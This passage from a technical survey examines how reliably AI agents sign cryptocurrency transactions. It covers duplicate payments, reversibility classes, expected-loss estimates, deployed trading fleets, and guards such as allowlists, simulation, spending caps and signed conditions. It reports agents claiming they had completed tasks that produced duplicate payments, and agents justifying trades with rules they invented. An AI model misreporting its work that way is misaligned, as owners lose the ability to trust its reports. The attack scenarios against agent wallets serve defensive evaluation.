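In a separate test on the customer task, Mansoor and colleagues compared the full wrapper with one that checks but never retries:

| Method | Success | Runs with duplicates |
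|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | 58% | 42% |
| Check, never retry | 80% | 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | 72% | 28% |

Most of the benefit came from checking. Retrying may have done some harm, although the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

### When checking isn't enough

An agent can correctly find that a payment has not gone through, send it again, and pay twice because the first request was only delayed. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no amount of checking prevents this unless the delay has a known limit.

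The proof compares a lost request with a delayed one. After a timeout, the agent can't tell them apart, because every check comes back empty. Suppose the agent's rule always completes the task within time T when a request is lost, and changes take time λ to become visible. The agent must then resend a lost request within T. If the original request is instead delayed by more than T + λ, the agent sees the same things up to that point, so it also resends the request. The original then executes as well.

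On Ethereum, a payment whose fee is too low can wait in the pending pool and execute much later, so an agent that follows Yin's rule can still pay twice. It can correctly establish that the first payment has had no effect, send another with a new nonce, and then see both execute. Reusing the first payment's nonce prevents this, because only one of the two can then execute. Solana transactions expire, which provides the limit that Li's proof requires.

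Li also measured how often agents make this mistake, in 25,930 runs with nine recent models. The agents used six simulated services for jobs such as charging cards and sending email, and were told to make every action happen exactly once. When a request had gone through and only the reply was lost, the strongest models created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker ones. The strongest models created duplicates in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice.

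These tests didn't involve blockchains, where delivering the same signed transaction twice does no harm because its nonce can be used only once. The result for delayed requests is more relevant, because if an agent signs a replacement transaction with a new nonce, both can execute.

Letting every action accept an idempotency key cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys in 98% of the runs where they could. All the remaining duplicates came from runs where the agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the retry. When software attached the keys for the agent, 99% of runs completed the task without a duplicate.

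In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. An owner who reads only the agent's messages would rarely learn that Alice had received two payments.

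## How often errors happen, and which can be undone

An error rate is a poor guide to losses unless we also know which errors can be undone. If an agent omits ten approvals, its owner loses at most ten transaction fees, but a single payment to the wrong address can lose the full amount.

### Degrees of irreversibility

A wrong transaction can end in five ways:

| Outcome | What the owner loses | Who can undo it |
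|---|---|---|
| A check stops it before signing | Nothing | Nobody needs to |
| It reverts | The fee | The chain does so automatically |
| It succeeds, but the owner can reverse it alone | A second fee | The owner |
| It succeeds, and reversing it takes somebody else's help | Time, and often part of the money | The recipient, a token's issuer or a court |
| It succeeds, and nobody can reverse it | Everything it moved | Nobody |

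Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, define similar classes for agents' actions of all kinds:

- R0: the action changes nothing outside the agent.
- R1: the agent can restore the earlier state exactly.
- R2: a known further action reaches a state the owner accepts as equivalent, at a limited and known cost.
- R3: recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort.
- R4: nobody can recall the action or make up for it.

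Exact restoration requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the agent can write that state back without anyone's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A blockchain meets the first condition because it keeps its whole history. But that history is public, which breaks the third condition, so strictly speaking nothing that executes on the chain can be R1. The record also doesn't give the sender any power to bring a payment back, even though it shows exactly where the payment went.

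Suppose an agent approves the wrong contract to spend 500 USDC, and the contract hasn't used the allowance. The mistake is R2 because the owner can pay a fee to set the allowance back to zero. It stops being R2 once somebody takes the tokens, which a malicious spender can still do before the cancellation executes. Waghmare and Sufi also put changes to access in R3, and an approval gives access to money, so a strict reader would classify the mistake as R3 from the start.

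A payment to a stranger is R3 if the sender can find the recipient and persuade or force them to return it, and R4 if not. If the agent got a digit of the address wrong, the payment is almost certainly R4, because nobody has the private key for the mistaken address.

Tokens sent to a contract can leave it only if its code has a function that moves them. If it has no such function, the payment is R3 if the contract's owner can replace the code and R4 otherwise.

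A stablecoin issuer can sometimes help after a mistaken transfer. USDC's contract lets Circle block an address from sending or receiving the token, which stops the tokens from moving but doesn't return them. USDT's contract also lets its issuer, Tether, destroy the tokens at a blocked address, and Tether can then issue the same amount to the original owner. Both cases are R3 because the issuer has to agree, and without a court order it has little reason to do so for a customer's own mistake. The issuer also has to act before the recipient swaps the tokens for ether, which no issuer can freeze.

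The same `transfer` call can therefore be R3 or R4, depending on the token and on who controls the receiving address. The chain doesn't record who controls an address, so an agent often can't classify its own payment. Even people with time to think disagree about these classes. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the project's draft ratings with an AI's help, Sufi gave the same rating in 75 cases and a harder-to-undo rating in 67.

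A plan with several steps is only as reversible as its worst step. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, express this as a score from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (exactly reversible). A person lists in advance how to undo each action and what undoing it costs, and a plan gets the lowest score of any step in it:

score of the plan = min(score of step 1, score of step 2, …).

For example, an agent might approve a router, swap 500 USDC for ether and send the ether to Alice. The owner can cancel the approval, and can swap back for about 0.6% in exchange fees, so those two steps would score close to 1. The payment to Alice scores 0, so the whole plan scores 0.

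POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.80. Kang and colleagues tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. It raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business, including four of the six for the airline. On the shop tasks, it blocked legitimate requests to return or exchange delivered goods. A cruder version that blocked nearly every change did about as well on the airline tasks, so the gains may have come from blocking more actions rather than from identifying which were reversible. The scores measure task completion rather than how much harm was prevented.

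On a blockchain, a rule like this would block every payment to another person. Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy has the same problem, because it never lets an agent carry out an R4 action on its own. An owner can use these classes to identify which mistakes would be permanent, but not to decide which payments to allow.

### Getting a mistaken payment back

Courts in several countries have ordered recipients to return mistaken transfers. In a Canadian case, a start-up sent a buyer ether worth C$495,000 instead of tokens worth C$780. As Oxford Law Blogs' *Cryptocurrency Transactions* (2018) recounts, the buyer at first refused to return the ether and moved it to an exchange. He then agreed to return it and withdrew it to his own wallet, but soon afterwards said a hacker had stolen it. He died a few days after the hearings began. The court let the start-up trace and recover the ether from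 whoever held it, but a court order can't move ether without the private key.

A South Korean court ruled that a customer of the exchange Bybit must return USDT worth 20.2 billion won (about $14 million). According to The Asia Business Daily's *Erroneous Payment of Tether Worth 20.2 Billion Won*, once Bybit had established that the transfer was a mistake, the customer had to prove a right to keep the money. The court also upheld Bybit's restrictions on the customer's account.

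In Malaysia, the High Court upheld an order that a customer return 11.3 bitcoins to the exchange Luno. The customer had offered 300,000 ringgit instead, but Luno refused because bitcoin's price changes daily. So even when a recipient is willing to give the money back, the recipient and sender may disagree about what counts as doing so.

In all three cases the sender knew who had received the money, and the sums were large enough to justify a lawsuit. Neither is true when an agent sends 500 USDC to an unknown address.

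### Expected loss

The average loss per transaction depends on how often errors happen, how many of them are silent, how much money they put at risk and how much the owner gets back:

expected loss = e × s × A × (1 − r) + e × (1 − s) × f

Here e is the share of transactions that go wrong, and s is the share of those errors that are silent. A is the average amount a silent error puts at risk, r is the average share of that amount the owner recovers, and f is the fee for a reverted transaction.

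Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments of $500 and a reverted transaction costs 12.5 cents. The error rates below are invented for illustration.

| Arrangement | Errors | Silent errors | Share recovered | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes raw calldata | 100 | 10 | 0 | $5,011 |
| A transaction builder writes it | 20 | 9 | 0 | $4,501 |
| The same builder, paying people who return half | 20 | 9 | 50% | $2,251 |

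The builder removes 80% of the errors but only 10% of the loss, because most of those errors would have caused the transaction to revert. Limiting payments to known recipients prevents far more of the loss, even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

Pan and colleagues' results give two of these quantities for real models. With examples in the prompt, GPT 5.2 got 30.3% of single-step requests wrong, and 15.5% of those errors were silent, or about 47 silent errors per 1,000 requests. If each involved $500 and none of the money could be recovered, the losses could reach $23,500. The actual total may be lower because a transaction that differs from the reference doesn't always lose the whole amount.

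The amount at risk can also be much larger than the amount in the request. Lobstar Wilde tried to give away about $300 of tokens but sent its entire holding. If one transaction in 1,000 empties a wallet that contains $50,000, the expected loss is $50 per transaction, ten times that of the raw-calldata agent in the table. Keeping half as much money in the wallet would reduce this expected loss as much as halving the error rate.

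### A hundred transactions in a row

A success rate of 99% sounds high, but an agent that trades every day soon reaches its hundredth transaction. If each one succeeds with probability 0.99 and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 100 succeed is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.366,

or about 37%. The chance falls below one half after 69 transactions.

| Success per transaction | 10 in a row | 100 in a row | 1,000 in a row |
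|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 66% | 1.7% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Errors are rarely independent. An agent that has the wrong decimals for a token will probably get every payment in that token wrong. Suppose 100 users each make 100 payments, and one user makes all of theirs in a token that the agent always gets wrong. If every other payment succeeds, the overall success rate is 99%, the same as if each payment independently had a 1% chance of failing, but all 100 errors fall on one user.

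Testers face the reverse problem of working out the error rate from a run without errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n clean transactions is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

If n test runs produce no errors, the error rate p is probably below about 3/n. This bound comes from n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A hundred clean runs therefore show only that the error rate is probably below 3%, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

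By this rule, the duplicate rate could be as high as 3.4% even though Yin reports 87 scheduled purchases without a duplicate. There is much less evidence on the newest models. *Proof-Gated Signing* gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten tasks, six of which contained planted malicious instructions. The transaction guard accepted everything Opus proposed on the four ordinary tasks. The error rate on such tasks could still be as high as 53% by the exact formula, which is more accurate than 3/n for so few runs.

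The bound also assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones and that the agent stays the same. If the owner switches to a new model, the count starts again. Even the same model can act differently on the same input. In their September 2026 study of trading agents, Barton and colleagues gave models each scenario three times and required them to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed what it traded, or whether it bought or sold, in 35% of the scenarios, and two Qwen3.7 models did so in 90–95%. Several of those choices may have been acceptable, but testing each scenario only once can't show how much a model's choices vary.

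### DX Terminal Pro

Deployed agents have produced far more transactions than any benchmark has. DX Terminal Pro was a 21-day event in early 2026 in which 3,505 agents traded their users' ether. The software called its model, Qwen3-235B, 7.5 million times, leading to about 300,000 actions on the chain and about $20 million of trading. Barton and colleagues, who ran the event, report that 99.9% of submitted transactions settled successfully.

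If that rate applies to all 300,000 actions, about 300 failed. Agents made 86 actions each on average. If failures were independent, about 92% of agents that made 86 actions would have had no failures.

The 99.9% figure covers only orders that passed the system's checks. It excludes malformed or forbidden orders, which the software rejected before submission. The figure also comes from the team's internal records, according to the September study.

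The agents could make very few of the mistakes that a general wallet agent can. Each time, the model had to call a tool to buy, sell or record an observation. For a trade, it chose one of 12 tokens and the amount, and ordinary software built the transaction. The smart contract that held the money let the agent's account swap tokens but not withdraw them, change the settings or call other contracts. The model couldn't pay the wrong person, encode a call badly, confuse two chains or forget an approval.

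The settlement rate therefore suggests that a narrow set of tools, backed by checks, can keep settlement failures rare over hundreds of thousands of transactions. We can learn almost nothing from it about how often Qwen3-235B would make those mistakes if it could.

A trade can also settle and still be wrong. In tests before the launch, agents justified 57% of their decisions to sell with rules they had made up, with names such as "Rule A". Changes to the prompt reduced this to 3%. In another case, agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours for a token whose price had crashed, although its holders were due compensation. The agents' prompt had described the crash before it mentioned the compensation.

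According to the September study, invented rules reappeared in the live event, affecting 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later. Even the lower figure is about 60 times the rate of settlement failures. Not every such trade went against its user's wishes, but the settlement figure can't be used to identify those that did.

The agents' returns are a separate matter from their errors, because a correct transaction can still be a bad investment. The median user ended with about half of what they had put in, and 16.2% made a profit. Buying and then selling a token cost about 4.5% in fees. Users as a group withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, so some must have done far better than the median.

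### The second fleet

The September study also covers a second group of 500 to 599 agents, which traded on the exchange Hyperliquid from June to August 2026. They had ten tools instead of three and could open leveraged positions. Most traded with pretend money at live prices. These simulated trades had no slippage, so they can't show what a missing price limit would have cost.

In one of the team's comparisons using this fleet's records, 14.9% of tool calls failed even though the message-delivery software reported success. Each call reached the tool and a reply came back, but the reply contained an error. An agent or dashboard that checks only the delivery status would count these failed calls as successful.

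In one 48-hour period, agents opened 35 positions, but 24 had no protective order to close them automatically because the software had hit a quota and didn't try again. A half-finished workflow on a blockchain is similar, in that each completed step looks fine but the user is left with a risk they didn't choose.

Another agent based 31 of its 32 positions on strategy instructions that someone had deleted, and it was still citing them three weeks later. The orders were valid, so only comparing them with the current instructions could reveal the mistake.

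### How many agents trade on their own?

An overall error rate for deployed agents is hard to estimate because many products sold as agents may not send transactions. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, started from about 1,900 crypto projects with an AI label and selected ten that offered investment services. Three actively traded pooled money, two moved deposits between interest-earning services, and five gave advice or simulated trades.

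Yu and colleagues' sample supports only a weaker claim than their conclusion that the "vast majority" of such agents do not trade autonomously. They chose the ten projects to cover different strategies and don't present them as representative. The two projects that moved deposits may also sign transactions without a person's approval, in which case five of the ten would do so. The survey describes projects as they were in November 2025, and the market has changed since.

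More importantly, for the four projects with public wallet addresses, Yu and colleagues could see what the wallets had done but not whether software or a person had started each transaction. An error-free record on the chain might therefore mean that the agent was reliable or that an employee corrected its mistakes.

Counting registered agents doesn't show how often errors happen either. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard that lets agents register an identity on a blockchain. More than 170,000 agents registered in its first few months, but the study found that far fewer were actually in use. Even Yin's record of 108 real operations leaves out the ones that failed.

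### Do low benchmark scores make agents unfit to sign?

The case against letting agents sign often starts from their benchmark scores. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Models get many transactions wrong in benchmarks.
2. They would get a similar share wrong in real use.
3. Those mistakes would cost users a lot of money.
4. Current models make as many mistakes as the models that researchers tested.
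5. Nothing else would stop the wrong transactions before signing.

If all five are true, letting an agent sign would be reckless. The first is true, although strict matching and broken tasks make some scores lower than they should be. With examples in the prompt, the best model in Pan and colleagues' test produced the right on-chain effect 71% of the time. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues gave their tasks to human users, so we don't know how people would do.

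The tests are in some ways harder than real use. The models Pan and colleagues tested had no tools, and the models Yang and colleagues tested had only one attempt at each single action. A deployed agent can usually read the chain and call a tool that builds the transaction.

In other ways, the tests are easier than real use. Yang and colleagues restored the wallet to the same state before every task, so no old allowances or pending payments could interfere. Their requests were also unusually clear: three language models rated the wording of all 373 templates and classed 336 as precise and none as vague. On a private copy of a chain, nobody else trades against the order and no lagging node returns an old balance. The benchmarks leave out most of the mistakes that Yin saw in a working system, such as repeated payments and reliance on outdated information.

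Some of these differences raise the error rate and others lower it, and nobody has measured their net effect. An owner can use a benchmark score to compare models on the same job, but not to predict how often an agent will fail when using a real wallet.

In Pan and colleagues' test, the great majority of wrong answers failed to execute, so they would have cost at most a fee. When the models were given examples, these failures made up between 84% and 98% of each model's wrong answers, including 92% of Claude Opus 4.5's.

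The remaining 8% still amount to 2.3% of all Opus's answers. At that rate, an agent that sends 100 transactions has about a 90% chance of at least one silent error. Retrying can make silent errors more common. If GPT 5.2 retried every failed transaction until one executed, with the same odds each time, its rate of silent errors would rise from 4.7% to 6.3%. An agent that learns from the error message might do better, or it might resort to an easy fix such as an unlimited approval.

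Silent errors also tended to make up a larger share of stronger models' errors. Without examples, fewer than 2% of the three weakest models' errors were silent, compared with 19% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. As models improve, errors that stop a transaction seem to decline faster than errors that let it through.

The share of faulty transactions that revert also depends on the kind of error. None of the costly trades in Kumar and colleagues' count reverted, because an exchange will fill a swap at a terrible price unless the order sets a limit that rules out that price.

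Newer models have probably changed these rates, but there are few direct measurements. Barton and colleagues report an internal test of one common job, building a swap on an Ethereum exchange, in which Claude 4 failed 13% of the time in May 2025 and Claude 4.6 failed 4% of the time in March 2026. If the failure rate kept falling by the same proportion each month, it would be a little over 1% by December 2026, but this forecast is weak because it rests on two results from one company, with no published number of attempts.

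Better models don't reduce every kind of error equally. Being better at writing transactions doesn't help an agent know whether a delayed payment will still arrive. In Li's tests, even the strongest models repeated an action in more than half of the runs in which the first request was only delayed.

Claude 4.6 failed the swap test about a third as often as the earlier model, with a success rate of 96%. When Barton and colleagues added their checks and other software around it, the success rate rose to 99.9%, cutting the remaining failures to about a fortieth.

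## Checks between the model and the signature

Suppose a user types "swap 500 USDC for ETH", and the agent adds a zero and leaves out the price limit. The draft transaction sells 5,000,000,000 base units, or 5,000 USDC, for a minimum output of zero. The wallet holds 20,000 USDC and the agent has already approved the router for 5,000, so nothing on chain would block the swap. In the pool with 2,500,000 USDC and 1,000 ether, it would return about 1.99 ether instead of the 0.2 the user expects.

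An agent's owner can put several checks between the draft transaction and the signing key. These checks have to examine the transaction itself, because reading the agent's explanation would not reveal an encoding or unit error. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, points out that an agent can reason correctly about a trade and still produce a wrong transaction through such an error.

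### Builders and allowlists

The draft goes first to the transaction builder. A builder with typed amounts accepts `5000 USDC` but rejects a bare `5000`, and it looks up the token's decimals itself. The model never handles base units, so it can't use the wrong number of decimals. A builder can also refuse a minimum output of zero or fill in a default, much as DeFiFlowBench's repair layer fills in missing limits. In this example, the builder does neither. It also has no record of what the user asked for, so it would encode 5,000 USDC even if the user had asked for 500.

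The next check is an allowlist of the contracts, functions and recipients that the agent may use. The faulty swap passes because it calls a known router and returns the ether to the user's own wallet. An allowlist is much better at catching wrong addresses. It would stop a payment with one wrong digit in Alice's address and, if it has separate entries for each chain, a call on Base to USDC's Ethereum address. But if the user regularly pays two people named Alice, it would not stop a payment to the wrong one.

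An allowlist identifies contracts by address, but some contracts let their owner replace the code behind that address. A contract that was safe when someone added it to the list may therefore not be safe later.

### Simulation

The software then runs the draft on a forked chain. The simulated wallet loses 5,000 USDC and gains 1.99 ether, and nothing reverts. A check that detects only failures therefore passes the swap, just as it would pass a payment of 500 USDC to Alice when the user asked for 5.

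Simulation is good at catching mistakes that make a transaction fail, such as a missing approval, a wrong function selector or an insufficient balance. The guard in *Proof-Gated Signing* used it to reject Claude Haiku's two malformed swaps. Those swaps would have reverted on-chain anyway, so the check saved only the fees and some time.

To catch the extra zero, another program has to compare the simulated changes with the request. If the request should take 500 USDC from the wallet and the simulation takes 5,000, the program refuses to sign. The program needs the request in a form it can read. If the model that drafted the transaction also writes this version of the request, it may put the extra zero in both. A simple parser that copies the number from the user's message is safer, although it can't handle every wording. For "15% of my BNB", the program also has to read the balance, and "sell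 some of my ether" contains no amount to compare.

### Why the executed result can differ

A simulation shows what a transaction would do in the current state of the chain, but that state can change before the transaction executes. Ghosh's *Proof-Gated Signing* calls this state drift. Other trades can move the price, the owner of an upgradeable pool can replace its code, or the owner of a token can raise the fee that its contract takes from each transfer. Any of these changes can make the result differ from a simulation that was accurate when it ran.

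The gap can also be long, because, as You and colleagues note, an ordinary token transfer never expires while it is pending.

Showing simulation results to a second model that reviews transactions can make it miss some attacks. Ghosh had Claude Opus 5.5 review transactions with and without the simulated results. With them, its approval rate for harmless activity rose from 85% to 98%, and it caught all five swaps at a fake pool, up from one. But it also approved all five swaps in which an attacker replaced the pool's code after the check, up from two. The simulations of those swaps had looked clean, but they described a state that no longer existed when the swaps executed. This is a convincing explanation for the extra approvals, although the tests were small.

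### Spending caps

A cap of $1,000 per transaction stops the faulty swap, but a cap of $10,000 doesn't. The owner has to set the cap above the largest trade they want the agent to make, so if the agent usually trades $500 but occasionally $10,000, most of its possible mistakes will fall under the cap.

A cap therefore limits a loss without preventing it. The cap should also cover total spending over time, because an agent can stay under a limit for each transaction and still make the same bad payment repeatedly. In one of Ghosh's attacks, an agent made 20 to 30 swaps at a pool that shortchanged it by about 1.8% each time. Each loss was small enough to pass the guard's check on individual swaps. Without a guard, the attacker gained between $5,700 and $10,800. A budget of $5,000 per session held the gain to between $4,530 and $4,760 in nine of the ten cases, and in the tenth the guard refused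 the first swap.

A cap in dollars depends on the token price used to apply it. Moonwell's false price valued cbETH at $1.12 when it was worth $2,200, so a $1,000 cap that used that price would have let the agent send almost 900 cbETH.

The agent also must not be able to change the cap. ERC-8196, an interface for agents' wallets published on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site, stores a maximum value per transaction and an expiry date in an on-chain policy. But if an implementation counts only the ether in the transaction's `value` field, a USDC payment of any size would pass, because that field is zero in a token transfer.

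### What a person sees before approving

If the draft transaction passes the earlier checks, a person may get to approve it. In Yin's wallet, the agent must call each tool that moves money twice. The first call returns a preview with the source, destination, amount and fees, and the software can't derive the signing key until a second call confirms the same transaction. The software once skipped this step because it read the text "false" as true.

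Yin proves that if this rule and six others hold, each request ends with either no transaction or exactly the previewed one, executed once. The proof deliberately doesn't cover whether the preview matches what the user meant. Yin leaves that to the user and thinks they can judge it in a fraction of a second.

Yin doesn't test that claim, and whether it holds depends heavily on what the approval screen shows. An Ethereum Foundation (2026) announcement describes the information in many wallets as accurate but hard to interpret without technical expertise. *Signed but Unbound* (2026), a study of the signatures that agents' wallets give for purchases, includes an approval screen from the popular wallet MetaMask that shows the amount in base units. On such a screen, the user in our example would have to notice that 5000000000 has one more zero than 500000000.

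### ERC-7730: readable prompts

An earlier standard, EIP-712, made some prompts easier to read. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) explains that EIP-712 lets a wallet show a message as separate fields, such as a recipient and a token amount. But a field's type doesn't tell the wallet how to display its value. The same integer type can hold a date, a percentage or an amount, and an amount is hard to interpret without knowing how many decimal places the token uses.

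Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7730*, propose a standard file that supplies the missing information. The developers of an application are expected to write one for their contracts. For a token payment, it works like this:

1. The file lists the token contract's address on each chain. The wallet checks that the transaction goes to one of them.
2. The file describes the function as `transfer(address to,uint256 value)`. The wallet removes the argument names, computes the selector a9059cbb and finds it in the calldata.
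3. The file gives a sentence with gaps, "Send {value} to {to}".
4. The wallet fills the first gap using the token's decimals and symbol, and the second with the address or a trusted name for it.

The user then reads "Send 5 USDC to Alice", or "Send 500 USDC to Alice" if the agent got the amount wrong. For the faulty swap, a suitable file could produce "Swap 5,000 USDC for at least 0 ETH". The extra zero in the USDC amount is easy to see. The missing price limit is also visible, but only a user who knows why a minimum matters would object to it.

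Castillo and colleagues intend the files for machines as well as people, so a checking program could use the same files to turn calldata into amounts it can compare with a request.

The standard is still a draft, although version 2.1 of the file format is already in use and a third version is in preparation. Coverage is the main practical problem. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* describes the difficulty of extending the system to millions of contracts and dozens of wallets. Contributors to the discussion thread *EIP-7730* disagree about what a wallet should do when somebody withdraws a file. One would have the wallet simply stop showing the readable prompt. Another wants wallets to distinguish a file that never existed from one that reviewers removed as malicious, since the user should probably stop if the file was malicious.

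### Approving the screen or approving the bytes

A readable prompt is useful only if it describes the transaction that the wallet signs. In February 2025, attackers changed the web interface of a wallet service used by the exchange Bybit. According to *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026), Bybit's staff saw what looked like a routine transfer but approved a call that replaced their wallet's code, and the attackers took more than $1.4 billion. An agent could cause the same mismatch without an attacker, for example by getting approval for a swap of 500 USDC and then rebuilding the transaction with an extra zero in the amount.

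European payment rules address this by tying each authentication code to one amount and one payee. If either changes, the code stops working. Alqithami proposes a similar record for agents. A policy program signs a decision to approve or reject, and the record contains:

- a hash of the structured request, called the intent
- the identity of the signing software that may use the approval
- a short expiry time
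- any tighter limits, such as a lower amount or an earlier deadline.

Any change to the intent produces a different hash, so an approval for 500 USDC can't cover an intent to swap 5,000. But the hash doesn't cover the calldata, so the signing software still has to verify that the calldata carries out the intent.

The design in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* closes this gap for exchange withdrawals. Several independent signers each decode the exact bytes and compare their effects with the approved intent. Each approval can be used only once. This protects against changes made after approval, but if the user approved 5,000 USDC by mistake, the bytes will match the approved intent and every signer will accept them.

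The weak point of human confirmation is how often people make that mistake. The trader who lost $50 million on Aave's website had seen a warning and ticked a box to accept it. This single case involved a bad price rather than a wrong amount, so we can't use it to estimate how often users would miss an extra zero, but it does show that warning users of a danger doesn't always stop them.

### Conditions that travel with the transaction

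A minimum output already protects a swap against price changes after signing. *Proof-Gated Signing* extends this idea to the whole wallet. The user's money sits in a smart-contract wallet, and a guard, which the agent can't bypass, holds the key. For each draft, the guard does the following:

1. It runs the draft on a forked chain and records the changes in balances, allowances and ownership of contracts.
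2. It refuses the draft if money would go to an unlisted person or if an unknown contract would keep an allowance.
3. It uses a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples to a mathematical statement, to check that the loss stays within a limit at every price within 0.5% of a reference price.
4. It turns the simulated result into conditions, such as the least ether that the wallet must receive, and checks that any result meeting them also respects the limit.
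5. It signs one transaction that contains both the draft and the conditions. The wallet runs the draft, tests the conditions and reverts everything if one fails.

In the tests, the limit on losses was

L ≤ 0.03 × V + $25,

where V is the value that leaves the wallet and L is the part of it that doesn't come back. Both leave out payments to approved recipients. Total losses in a session also had to stay below $5,000.

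For the faulty swap, V is $5,000. With ether at $2,500, the wallet gets back about $4,975, so L is $25, far below the limit of $175. The guard accepts the swap and adds the condition that the wallet must receive at least 99% of the simulated output, or about 1.97 ether. This fixes the missing price limit but not the extra zero.

The guard would also refuse the swap of 250,000 USDC in the same pool, which loses about $23,000. But it would sign a payment of 500 USDC to Alice when the user asked for 5, because it never compares a payment with the user's request, and in the tests Alice was an approved recipient who could get up to $20,000.

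### How the guards compared

Ghosh tested the guard on a private chain with a wallet holding about $1.85 million. The 260 scenarios were ten versions each of 14 kinds of attack and 12 kinds of harmless activity. A scenario counted as harmful if, with no guard, more than $1 reached an attacker or a burned account, or if a vault (a contract holding some of the wallet's money) changed owner. This definition doesn't depend on any guard's rules, which makes the comparison fairer.

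| Guard | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios allowed | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation with the loss limit | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Full guard, without checks on what recipients get | 86.4% | 97.5% | $80,000 |
| Full guard | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

In 50 of the 140 harmful scenarios, the attacker changed something after the check. Simulation missed all 50 and the allowlist missed 40. With the full guard, 40 of the 50 transactions reverted. The other ten executed normally because the attacker, who could read the conditions, found no profitable way to trade within them.

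Simulation with the loss limit prevented 81 of the remaining 90 harmful scenarios, the same number as the full guard, and the allowlist prevented all 90. The full guard's lead comes entirely from changes after the check, so its value to an owner depends on how often such changes happen. Ghosh didn't measure how often they happen on a real chain and calls measuring it the most valuable next step.

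Checking the amount each recipient receives matters because some tokens take a fee from each transfer. In ten scenarios, the token's owner raised that fee after the simulation. The wallet would have sent the intended amount, but the recipient would have received only 10–70% of it. The first version of the guard credited the amount sent instead of the amount received, a related flaw that an independent audit found before publication.

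Ghosh wrote both the guard and the scenarios, so the 93.6% figure doesn't predict how many real attacks the guard would stop. The test gives even less evidence about honest mistakes because it contains hardly any wrong amounts. Under its rules, the guard would let many wrong amounts through.

### ERC-8211: assertions inside a batch

*Smart Batching* (Javor, Dujmušić and colleagues, 2026) proposes ERC-8211, a similar idea that may become a standard. It is a format for batches in which the wallet fills in amounts during execution. The agent can write "whatever the wallet now holds" instead of guessing how much a swap will return. The batch can also contain assertions, conditions that make the whole batch revert if they fail.

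The proposal's discussion page, *ERC-8211*, gives this example:

1. Swap 100 USDC for wrapped ether, with about 0.05 expected.
2. Assert that the wallet holds at least 0.04 wrapped ether.
3. Lend all the wrapped ether in the wallet.

The swap returns 0.0495, the assertion holds and the wallet lends 0.0495. An ordinary batch that tried to lend exactly 0.05 would have reverted.

The assertion in the example is also too weak. Its floor of 0.04 accepts a result 20% below the expected one, and it tests the wallet's total balance rather than the increase. If the wallet already held one wrapped ether, the assertion would pass even if the swap returned nothing, and the third step would then lend the ether the user already had. The wallet in *Proof-Gated Signing* avoids this by comparing balances before and after. With ERC-8211, whoever writes the batch has to allow for the existing balance. If the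 model writes it, the assertion can contain the same kinds of mistakes as the transaction.

A reviewer on the same page pointed out that the comparisons treat negative numbers as very large positive ones, and that a batch can't require that at least one of two conditions be met. The proposers agreed with both points and said they were working on changes.

The Defiant's *Biconomy, Ethereum Foundation Unveil Execution Standard for AI Agents* dates the draft standard's publication to 6 April 2026. Biconomy, the company behind the draft, says it has run the underlying method in production for more than a year, but this is its own account and covers only its specialised wallets.

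### Which check catches which failure

The table shows how the checks apply to other failures if software derives the chain's conditions from the draft, as *Proof-Gated Signing* does, and the comparison uses a correct version of the request.

| Failure | Builder | Allowlist | Simulation | Comparison with request | Spending cap | Conditions on the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly encoded call | Yes | Sometimes | Usually | Yes | No | No |
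| Missing approval | If it builds every step | No | Yes | Yes | No | The swap reverts anyway |
| 500 USDC to Alice instead of 5 | No | No | No | Yes | If the cap is below $500 | No |
| 5 USDC to a stranger | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Swap with no minimum output | If it requires one | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Unlimited approval for a known router | No | No | No | If it includes allowances | No | No |
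| Second payment after a false failure report | No | No | No | No | If it exceeds the daily limit | No |
| Pool's code changes after the check | No | No | No | No | Limits the loss | Yes |

The person who made the request could compare the transaction with it instead. They know what they meant, but they don't always read carefully.

Checking a transaction against the request does not reliably stop a duplicate payment, because the duplicate also matches the request. Preventing duplicates requires separate safeguards, such as reusing the nonce when retrying. Signed permits need their own check, because a guard that examines only transactions misses them.

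### Testing a safety layer on four models

Yin tested the wallet's safety layer with 60 prompts designed to provoke eight of the failures seen in real use. The agent passed if it produced the expected outcome. If the action should not have been completed, a refusal, a preview or a clarifying question also counted as a pass.

| Model | Passed without the layer | Passed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10.2% | 81.7% |
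| MiniMax-M2.7-highspeed | 10.0% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 31.7% | 36.8% |

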